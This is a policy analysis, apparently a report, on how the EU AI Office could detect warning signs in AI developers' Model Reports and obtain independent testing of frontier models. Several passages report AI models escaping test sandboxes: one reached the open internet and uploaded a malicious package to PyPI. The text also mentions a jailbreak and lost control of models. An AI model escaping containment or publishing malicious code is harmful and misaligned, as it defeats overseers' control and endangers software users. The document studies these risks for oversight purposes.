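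A rule set in advance to act only when the value expected from the trend fell outside the interval would have missed that jump. Task lengths had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so the expected figure for Opus 4.6 was about 6.5 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster doubling time of four months, which would have made it nearly 8. Both figures fall inside the interval, even though the best estimate was nearly double what the old trend predicted. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally but still concluded that forecasts made in January had been much too conservative. The Office should probably do likewise and treat a best estimate far above the trend as enough reason for a phone call, while keeping the stricter statistical test for anything that would delay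 a product.

The rule should also use the rate of growth rather than a fixed number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a "24-hour" model might really be a 10-hour or a 55-hour one. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

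Equal multiples in time horizon don't always mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This matters less for the leading models, which are already past that range, than for small models that are just crossing it and will seem to improve extremely fast.

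The biggest problem is the choice of tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. It measures the length of task that models complete successfully 80% of the time. For the best models in September, a reconstruction from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied.

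Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks using tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. That seems at least partly right. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the tasks in the internal data may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. METR has found a similar gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, used longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on work that needed judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America.

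An official could therefore read "27 hours" in one company's report and "12 minutes" in another's when the two models are about equally able. The Office has to track the growth of each kind of figure separately. Which figure matters more depends on the risk. The benchmark figure may be the better guide to cyber risk, since a hacker can keep trying. The internal figure is more informative about whether AI could run a company's research, because that work needs to come out right most of the time.

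### OpenAI's research tasks

AI that speeds up AI research is a good test of this method because it would shorten the time between models, and with it the time the Office has to act on any other warning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

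The Office should want to know about a doubling in seven months, but before raising an alarm, a reader should check whether the tasks stayed the same. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, and as they learned what the agents were good at, they may have handed over more of that work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run models for users. If staff handed over only these two kinds of work, and checks rose from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall success rate would climb from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

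A change in the mix of the two kinds of work can't be the whole explanation here, because the March figure of 23% is lower than the agents' October success rate on even the harder kind. The agents almost certainly got better, but the reader can't tell by how much without the success rate for each kind of work in both months. The Office could reasonably ask OpenAI for those rates.

The same problem arises with indicators from outside the companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared several of them in spring 2026. The combined revenue of frontier companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew any faster than before.

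An official who relied on Model Reports might not have known that the success rate of OpenAI's agents was rising. The Code requires a developer to describe how it has used a model to develop other models, but not to report a success rate on its staff's daily work. OpenAI chose to publish one, and the Office could read it on 18 November along with everybody else. If the rise was steady, the rate had already passed a third by the end of June.

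### Anthropic's pace of research

Anthropic published less than OpenAI but showed METR far more of what it had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

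The headline figure is quite uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimates vary partly because such an index has no natural unit. If the analyst assumes that the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty, the same scores show an acceleration instead of a steady climb.

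METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October, with other factors mattering more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stressed that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Someone with only Anthropic's own publications would have found this conclusion much harder to reach. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger of its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and said that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from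 automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public. So a careful reader in February could have seen that the argument was weak but could not have known whether the conclusion was wrong.

The first strong hint came in the summer. Anthropic had disclosed that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. On 8 July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate the resulting gain in a researcher's effective output, and got more than twofold with every model. The estimate assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with it. A gain in a researcher's output also isn't the same as a gain in the company's pace. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at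 their own work (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), while METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. Still, Kwa's calculation used one public number and would have justified a letter from the Office in July.

In its public risk report from August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's own threshold is roughly a doubling. Brinsa compared this wording with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

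The public sentence was not false, but "not yet" leads readers to imagine more distance to go than the figure of 1.97 would. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, about sixteen weeks after 15 July.

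Public readers got better figures in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. Someone who read each card by itself might have filed both as routine, but keeping a record of the estimates would have given them a fair idea of what was coming.

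### What the AI Office would have seen

The Office would have been better placed than the public, because Model Reports arrive almost unredacted. Anthropic could hardly have sent it the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" while redacting the estimate behind it. But an unredacted report still contains only what the developer had to include, and Anthropic's risk report is a different document from the Model Report the Code requires. METR used data on each stage of training, computing power, staff numbers, forecasts for a future model and about fifteen interviews. The Code requires the test results and a high-level outlook for the next six months, which might include none of the information METR used.

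The most serious gap is that the Office gets a full report on a model only when it goes on sale. Scores from Anthropic's internal models ruled out the possibility that there had been a single jump at Mythos and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz wrote that one could argue for this by looking only at the public models, and those are the models the Office would have been looking at.

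Filling this gap wouldn't take much paperwork. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful facts in the assessment was the date a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. The Office could ask every developer once a quarter for that date and one composite score for each major internal model. These would reveal very little about how a company built the model, and the Office would see a change of pace months earlier.

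METR has also tried reading without the extra access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called the result "relatively lightweight". An official with an unredacted Model Report and no interviews would be in a similar position. The full assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 140 working days, compared with the 20 days that the earlier illustration allowed for a close reading of one report. The Office could do perhaps one or two such assessments a year without neglecting everything else, so it needs a way to choose where to do them.

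### Two alarming reports in forty

Even a good reader will raise mostly false alarms if alarming reports are rare. Suppose the Office receives 40 reports a year and two are truly alarming. A reader who catches 80% of the alarming reports and wrongly flags 10% of the other 38 will raise, on average, 1.6 real alarms and 3.8 false ones a year. Only about 30% of the 5.4 alarms would be real.

All of these figures are invented, and the share of alarming reports is the one nobody knows. If there were one alarming report a year instead of two, only 17% of the alarms would be real. The table uses two a year and compares readers who are slower or quicker to raise an alarm.

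| Reader | Alarming reports caught | Routine reports flagged | Alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Alarming reports missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to raise an alarm | 50% | 2% | 1.8 | 57% | 1.0 |
| In between | 80% | 10% | 5.4 | 30% | 0.4 |
| Quick to raise an alarm | 95% | 30% | 13.3 | 14% | 0.1 |

Which reader the Office should want depends on what it does after an alarm. If it questions the developer and repeats the most important tests, the earlier illustration suggests that each alarm would take about 40 extra days of expert work, or about 530 days a year with the quick reader. Close reading already takes 800 of the roughly 1,600 days available, so the Office would have enough time for this. If every alarm led to an assessment like METR's, the same reader's alarms would take more than 1,800 days on top of the reading, and the Office would run out of staff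 time by the summer.

So the Office should raise alarms freely and keep its first response to each one small. Answering a one-page letter about why a score rose takes the developer an afternoon. Suppose the answers let officials dismiss 80% of the false alarms but also lead them to wrongly dismiss 10% of the real ones. For the reader in the middle row, about 2.2 alarms a year would remain, and 65% of them would be real, which is enough to justify a manager freeing up someone's time.

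False alarms do harm beyond the staff time they take up. A company that has delayed a launch over nothing will argue harder next time, and its complaint may reach a commissioner who is also trying to attract AI investment. Within the Office, colleagues may put off dealing with a fifth memo after four alarms in a row have come to nothing, which is likely to happen with a 30% hit rate. The Office can reduce this harm by telling its managers beforehand that most alarms will be false and by recording each one as a question answered.

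A missed alarm is usually worse, because the reports are confidential and there may be no second reader. The reader in the middle row misses at least one of the two alarming reports in 36% of years. Nobody would notice at the time, since a missed report looks the same as a routine one in the file. Any harm might come from a model that helps with a weapon, or from a company whose research has sped up so much that the Office's next six-month update describes a model two generations old.

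The Office can't learn from ordinary work how often it catches a warning, because it doesn't see the ones it misses. It could estimate this by having staff practise on old cases. For example, it could give staff who haven't followed the story Anthropic's reports from February and August, mixed with routine ones, and see who flags the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2". Twenty or thirty such documents would be enough for a rough estimate, and would also show which parts of a report people skip.

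### Common formats and shared measures

A common reporting format would make most of this easier. The Code already sets the headings, but it lacks a short table in which every developer gives the same facts in the same units. For each risk, the table would show the new and old models' scores on the same test, the time and tools each model had, and anything the developer changed. When a developer replaces a test, it could run the old and new tests on both models. Those few extra runs would let officials join the two series of scores.

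Developers are already moving in this direction on their own. Naam credits OpenAI with setting the standard for data on internal use, says that Google appears to be following, and calls Anthropic's redactions "irresponsible". It would be easier for the Office to ask all three for what OpenAI already publishes than to invent and defend a new measure.

Anthropic and OpenAI each report a version of the Epoch index, but each decides which benchmarks go in, so the two versions may not measure the same thing. The Office could ask for the underlying scores and calculate one index for all developers. It may not yet have the statisticians to do this, but the method isn't secret, and METR lists technical assistance to the European AI Office among its activities.

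Even a single index can mislead when companies prepare for it differently. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second explanation is right, models trained hard for the tests will look more capable than they are. Making a measure official would give companies more reason to train for it, so the Office should keep a few tests unannounced.

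A format can also go out of date, and developers' lawyers would soon learn to fill in the table with the least revealing numbers that satisfy the wording. The AI Office would therefore need to revise the format every year and keep asking open questions, but a format would still be worth having.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Developers already have to forecast when they will reach their next risk tier. These forecasts could be much more useful to the Office if it asked for numbers and later checked them. Cotra's January forecast is a good example. It gave a median task length of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of a figure below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. By early March, Cotra could check the forecast against evidence, and published the comparison under a title that admitted the mistake.

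Forecasts help because they record what informed people expected before they saw the result. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. When people who follow the subject full-time all underestimate the acceleration, the Office should take notice even if no developer has crossed a threshold.

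If ten developers each honestly forecast a range whose top their model has a 20% chance of exceeding, two models will exceed it on average even if nothing unusual has happened. Developers also have a reason to forecast high if they know officials will question them whenever a model beats its forecast. The Office can discourage this by also questioning developers whose models keep falling short, and by comparing developers' forecasts with those of outsiders who have nothing to gain.

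### Reading with AI

Language models could do much of the clerical work, such as comparing each report with the last, checking sums and keeping a list of what each developer had promised. With the raw survey data, a model would very likely have caught the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a "no" in February. This could save weeks for an office that receives 40 long documents a year.

Deciding whether a change matters is a different task, and models are worse at it. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reading a Model Report isn't the same as either task, but a safety case is an argument, and an official has to judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion. A tool that summarised Anthropic's August report might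 well have repeated "not yet by a factor of 2", because that was the company's own summary.

The Office could measure how reliable such a tool is before depending on it. Staff could take old reports, delete some tests and change some time limits, and count how many of the changes the tool found. They should also try reports that have a reassuring summary but mention the alarming fact in a footnote. If the tool finds 95% of the deleted tests but only 40% of the facts in footnotes, it can handle the comparison tables while people read the footnotes. The Office would need to repeat the exercise whenever it changed the model, and to keep the results from developers, who could otherwise learn what the tool misses.

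## Running independent tests: in-house work, contractors and other EU bodies

The AI Office can settle some doubts about a Model Report by writing to the developer, but others remain until somebody outside the company runs the model. In the earlier example, a new model solved 55% of a set of hard hacking tasks, and the developer's threshold for stronger safeguards was 70%. If an official asks whether the model would pass 70% if given eight times as long per task, the developer may truthfully reply that it hasn't tried. The AI Office then has to run the test, find somebody else who can, or wait for the next report.

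### What it takes to repeat one test

The tester needs lawful access to the right version of the model. Anyone at the Office can use the version on sale, but it refuses many hacking requests, so a low score might show only that its safeguards work. The tester needs a helpful-only version, ideally with its written reasoning, and only the developer can supply both.

The tester also needs computers that the model can't escape from. A public body can get this wrong, as two of the richest AI companies have. OpenAI's models got out of a test in July. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, and that one had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

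Keeping the tests secret is hard. Developers rarely hand over a model's weights, so testers usually have to send their tasks to a model running on the developer's own machines. If the developer keeps those tasks, even by accident, they may end up in the next model's training data and be useless for testing it.

Testing hacking ability requires many new tasks. With 100 tasks, a score near 55% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to rule out 70%. With 25 tasks, the margin is nearly 20 points, which is too wide to rule it out. In biology, the test material itself can be dangerous, because whoever marks the answers must know how to do what the questions describe. Much of the information a tester would need about nuclear weapons is classified, and France is the only EU country that has these weapons.

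Finally, someone has to get the model to perform as well as it can and work out what the result means. A team that gives the model poor tools will underestimate what the model can do, and may not realise that the tools were the limit.

### The AI Safety unit and its contractors

The AI Safety unit does not appear to have published a testing tool or an evaluation of any model. It may well have run tests without publishing them, since the results would often contain company secrets and releasing the questions would spoil them for future use. But outsiders have no example of the unit's work to judge how well it tests models.

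The AI Office's public work on testing so far is mostly about tests that others run. At a workshop in July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The workshop report came out in October and gives only the Office's current views. A scoring system could settle how much income from one developer makes an evaluator dependent, which the Code leaves open.

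For much of its own testing, the Office planned from the start to hire contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the value of the tender as €9,080,000, and MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported in May 2025 that it had opened. The tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (European Commission, 2025), divides the work into six lots. Five cover one kind of risk each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The contractors for these lots are to provide, in varying amounts,

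- workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and which thresholds should cause concern;
- new tests that stay private to the Commission;
- existing public tests, fitted into the same scheme;
- a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing risk with these tests;
- complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming and human uplift studies;
- regular briefings on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques.

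The sixth lot pays for software, help with cloud computing and methods for testing models on long agent tasks.

This is a sensible list. Private tests are hard for developers to train for, and the thresholds may be even more useful. An official who now thinks OpenAI's danger threshold on the protein test is too high has only a hunch to weigh against the company's survey of experts. If the Office had its own threshold, it could ask OpenAI to explain the difference.

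The budget is small, though, at about €1.5 million per lot if split evenly. On invented but plausible figures, running 100 hacking tasks five times each at €40 of computing per run would cost €20,000, while an uplift study with 100 paid participants, expert graders and a laboratory could cost €400,000. At those prices, €1.5 million would cover three uplift studies and leave about €300,000 for everything else on the list.

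The notice does not name the winners, and who they are matters because the field is small. METR, which assists the AI Office, also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio have tested Astra for OpenAI. A contractor that tests a model for its developer and later for the Commission has a reason to hope that its first report was right. The Office could use its planned scoring system on its own contractors as well as on those the developers choose.

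### The Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, can give the AI Office researchers and computers without a tender, and the two bodies jointly run the Scientific Panel's secretariat. In late 2025 the JRC published six reports on general-purpose models, covering their capabilities, how to categorise them and how to evaluate their risks, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. Such work helps the Office decide which models the rules should cover and which tests to trust.

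The JRC also tests models. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the JRC was comparing Chinese models with leading American and European ones to learn their capabilities, limitations and risks. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the JRC could run the Chinese ones on its own secure computers without asking their developers for special access. It therefore controls which version it tests, which computers it uses and how secret the tests are, control that almost no outside tester has with a closed model.

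A second Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of these tests. A study of what models are good for can still find a dangerous ability, but the researchers will rarely spend a week trying to make a model do something terrible. The AI Office could ask the JRC to spend some time on this. The JRC also has a long history in nuclear research, which might help with one of the fields where test material is hardest to get.

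### ENISA, a specialist in defence

ENISA, the EU's Greece-based cybersecurity agency, has had more publicity for testing frontier models than the AI Office has. Stanciuc reported that by October it had access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and was also testing a couple of Chinese ones. ENISA also has a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum, a body of academics, companies and civil society groups that advises on the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

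ENISA helps Europe defend its networks, so its staff want to know whether a model can find flaws in a hospital's software before criminals do, and how quickly the hospital can fix them. The AI Office wants to know what the criminals could do with the same model. These questions overlap because finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it. But an agency that only tests whether a model can find flaws won't learn whether the model can turn them into working attacks, which ExploitBench measures.

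ENISA and the JRC are building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where power companies, hospitals and others can try AI tools on mock networks. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, likewise says in a footnote that such testing differs from checking a model under the AI Act and "requires different skills and resources". Participants will bring their own access to the models and pay their own costs, so the platform won't give the AI Office any model version it couldn't otherwise get.

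ENISA also can't help with most of the other risks. An expert in network security can't judge a plan for growing a virus, for example. ENISA's access adds most in cybersecurity, which the Office already knows better than most other fields.

### How ENISA got access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic presented Mythos, a model with such strong hacking ability that the company limited access to a group of vetted organisations under Project Glasswing. No EU body was among them. The Commission could only ask for access, because its powers to demand it did not begin until August.

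OpenAI made the first offer. In May George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the company's talks, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. On 11 May a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, welcomed the offer and said the Commission wanted something similar from Anthropic. But he could not yet say whether ENISA, the AI Office or DG CNECT would get the access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Almost two years after the AI Office opened, the Commission had apparently not decided who would test a frontier model if a company offered one.

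Anthropic was slower, and declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, citing short notice. Thirty members from six political groups then pressed Virkkunen to get ENISA access, The Next Web reported. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded, correctly at the time, that EU regulators depended on companies cooperating voluntarily.

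At the end of May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, as Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) had reported they would. Within days Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, the first for any EU agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But ENISA couldn't start because the EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quoted officials who would welcome only "potential future access".

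In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with more restrictions, to the public. Three days after the public release, the US government ordered both models taken offline, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic employees outside the United States lost access, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

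On 2 August the Commission gained its powers over developers and said it would seek access to models if necessary. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which has better hacking and biology skills (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was also testing Mythos 5, following "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

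ENISA began testing Mythos 5 after a stronger version had come out, but it did not get that version. Techzine reported that ENISA's access to Mythos 5 covers defensive use only. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received, so it is unclear whether the agency could switch off the safeguards. The Commission announced no findings. Its statement named only ENISA, and there is no public information on whether anyone at the AI Office has used Mythos 5.

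The Next Web and BDM both linked ENISA's tests to Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets out what developers must do. The Commission's own power to evaluate a model comes from Article 92, and its talk of constructive engagement suggests that it never used that power. The case therefore shows what the EU can get by asking, with an implied threat for the last few weeks, and is a poor guide to what the Office could get by compelling developers to cooperate.

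Anthropic's caution explains only part of the delay. The EU also needed time to arrange secure access, and the American order took up part of June. ENISA already had access to earlier OpenAI models and got access to Astra quickly, which suggests that the first agreement with a company takes the longest. The AI Office could draw up such agreements with every developer near the frontier before it needs to test any particular model. They would cover security, model versions and who may see the results.

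An agreement won't help if the US government forbids the company to honour it. An American company that receives a European demand during an export ban would have to break one government's rules, and it would probably break Europe's. The Commission and ENISA are writing a "blueprint", due by the end of 2026, for access to models with strong hacking abilities. It should include plans in case a company or foreign government cuts Europe off. But the blueprint will be guidance, and The Record noted that the action plan behind it has no legal force.

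### What British and American testers had

The UK's AI Security Institute was among the first testers of Mythos outside the United States. By mid-June, while ENISA was still waiting for access, the institute had found that the early version, Mythos Preview, completed expert-level hacking tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS. The table compares the institute's access with ENISA's.

| Model | UK's AI Security Institute | ENISA |
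|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested it, with a public result by mid-June | Offered a place in Project Glasswing at the end of May |
| Mythos 5, June | Not reported | Testing confirmed on 10 September, for defensive use |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No access, according to Techzine's source | No access |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested it, with results in OpenAI's system card | Access within about a week |

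The British lead was probably several months on Mythos, but much shorter on Astra. The lack of access to Mythos 5.1 fits earlier reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute also has to keep replacing its tests. In December, Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) reported that OpenAI models had solved the hardest one.

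CAISI, the American institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The June order also showed that the American government can decide who else can use them. No European tester has a comparable advantage.

The EU benefits from British work even without access of its own. The Commission's July action plan claims that AI is getting better at hacking without human help, and supports this with the institute's research on how long a task models can complete. Officials can learn a lot from such published research for free. But the institute chooses what to test and publish, and it may not be studying the model the AI Office is worried about.

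### Sixty experts, part-time

The EU's best source of people who understand these tests is probably the Scientific Panel. The European Commission lists 60 members, most of whom work in universities, appointed for a renewable term of 24 months. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the biosecurity specialists Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu. The unit could call on people like Nelson and Pannu when several reports arrive at once and its own biologists can't keep up.

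The panel can recruit people whom the Office's own citizenship rule would exclude. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) requires that at least four-fifths of the panel's members come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Going by the nationalities listed, 49 of the 60 members do, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include American, British and Canadian experts.

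The panel advises the Office on which models pose systemic risks, helps develop tools and methods for evaluating them, supports national authorities and can send the Office a qualified alert about a dangerous model. On 9 October it held a special meeting on recent incidents in which companies lost control of their models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. The meeting is encouraging because the panel would be no use for warnings if it only reviewed templates.

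The weak point is members' time, since the call sets no working hours and requires only the effort their tasks need. Members can't pass the work to a colleague or a doctoral student. The Commission pays them only when they serve as rapporteur (lead author) or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested, and otherwise covers only travel and similar expenses. A member who looks into a worrying model without being asked therefore seems to work unpaid.

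If each panel member gave one day a month, the Office would gain 720 expert days a year, nearly half of the 1,600 days the unit had for reading reports in the earlier illustration. But members would work only when they were free, so a professor with lectures until Friday couldn't spend the week repeating a test. A day spent reading someone else's results also doesn't replace a day spent testing the model. The panel is much better suited to checking how the Office or a contractor plans to run a test, which might take an expert two hours and prevent a month of wasted work.

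The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict. Members can't work for an AI developer or have a contract with one. They must declare their jobs, research funding and board roles from the past five years, along with current investments, and the Commission publishes these declarations. Conflicts involving members' employers are harder to handle. Marius Hobbhahn is on the panel because he knows how to test models for deception, but he co-founded Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, so he should not review Apollo's work on Astra. The secretariat has to resolve such conflicts task by task. Since the AI Office is half of that secretariat, it also has a large say in which members advise it.

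### Two plans for 2027

In the July action plan, the Commission acknowledged that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU, and promised to support a European one. The new body should start work in 2027, must cover cybersecurity and may extend to biology. It would test what models can do and how well their safeguards work, and produce "early warning signals when risks are identified".

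This is the closest the Commission has come to planning for warnings as well as compliance. But the new body is supposed to serve both the AI Office and developers that want an outside evaluation, and a tester that relies on developers for business has the same problem as the contractors. The Commission could reduce this problem by paying the body's basic costs itself and requiring it to send every result to the Office and the developer at the same time.

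The AI Office is also looking into "embedded" evaluations, in which outside testers spend an extended period at a company with access similar to an employee's. Its *Call for participants* (European Commission), published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027. The workshop's questions include whether these testers should see internal models and training data, what they may publish and who should judge whether they are qualified.

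Embedding testers in AI companies could let the Office learn about models before they go on sale. METR needed something close to embedded access to find out how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Lena himself proposes a public list of the choices behind a safety claim, which would let officials compare those choices between companies. The two ideas would work well together, since an embedded tester with such a list would know what to ask about. But a workshop in January falls far short of embedding testers, and the companies have not agreed to any of this.

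### Is a small core team enough?

The Commission assumes in its plans that a small team can buy in most of its testing. There are good reasons for this approach. Contractors, like secondments, suit skills that the Office needs only occasionally, and a company that tests models all year will know more about elicitation than an official who rarely does it. Other regulators work in a similar way; the European Medicines Agency, for example, does not run the clinical trials on which it bases its opinions on new drugs.

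The comparison with drug trials is less reassuring than it looks because methods for testing AI change within months. Drug trial methods have been stable for decades, and the people who assess the trials have seen hundreds. An official who has never run an AI test may accept a contractor's score without asking how the contractor counted the model's refusals.

Some mistakes are easy to catch in-house. Suppose a contractor runs 100 tasks, and faulty software spoils 30 of them. If the unit reruns 10 randomly chosen tasks on its own software, it has about a 98% chance of picking at least one spoiled task. If the fault affects only 10 tasks, the chance is 67%. Such a check might take two people one week, so checking ten contractor reports a year would use 100 expert days, about 6% of the time in the earlier illustration.

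Repeating tasks won't reveal a mistake that affects all of them equally. If the contractor gave the model a poor set of tools, and the unit uses the same tools, both will get the same low score. Only someone who knows how to get better results from the model will notice, and people learn that by testing models regularly. So the sceptics are right that the Office can't judge its contractors without testing skills of its own, but it doesn't need to repeat every test. Perhaps six or eight people who spend most of their time on testing, with at least one for each main risk, could check the contractors' work and run an urgent test themselves. The AI Safety unit probably has some of these people already, but its managers would have to keep meetings from taking up their testing time.

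The team could start with open-weight models, as the JRC has. It could test them without any company's permission and without developers seeing the tests. Because none of the large Chinese developers has signed the Code, these tests might also be the Office's best source of information about models such as Kimi K3.

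## From concern to action: procedures and how long they take

Suppose an official has read the report on the model that solves 55% of the hard hacking tasks, and a quick test by the unit has made the official more worried. The Commission's options run from an informal conversation to a fine, and it doesn't have to take them one at a time. The law sets very few time limits, so how quickly the Commission responds is mostly up to the Commission.

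### Talking first

The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and expected to hold at least as many of them as before once its powers took effect. It keeps the formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. Starting with a dialogue makes sense for most questions, because an engineer can often explain a strange score on a call in ten minutes, while a letter has to go through the company's lawyers. But a dialogue has no deadline, so a developer could give half an answer in October and promise the rest for November without breaking any rule. The Office should decide before the first call when it will switch to a formal request.

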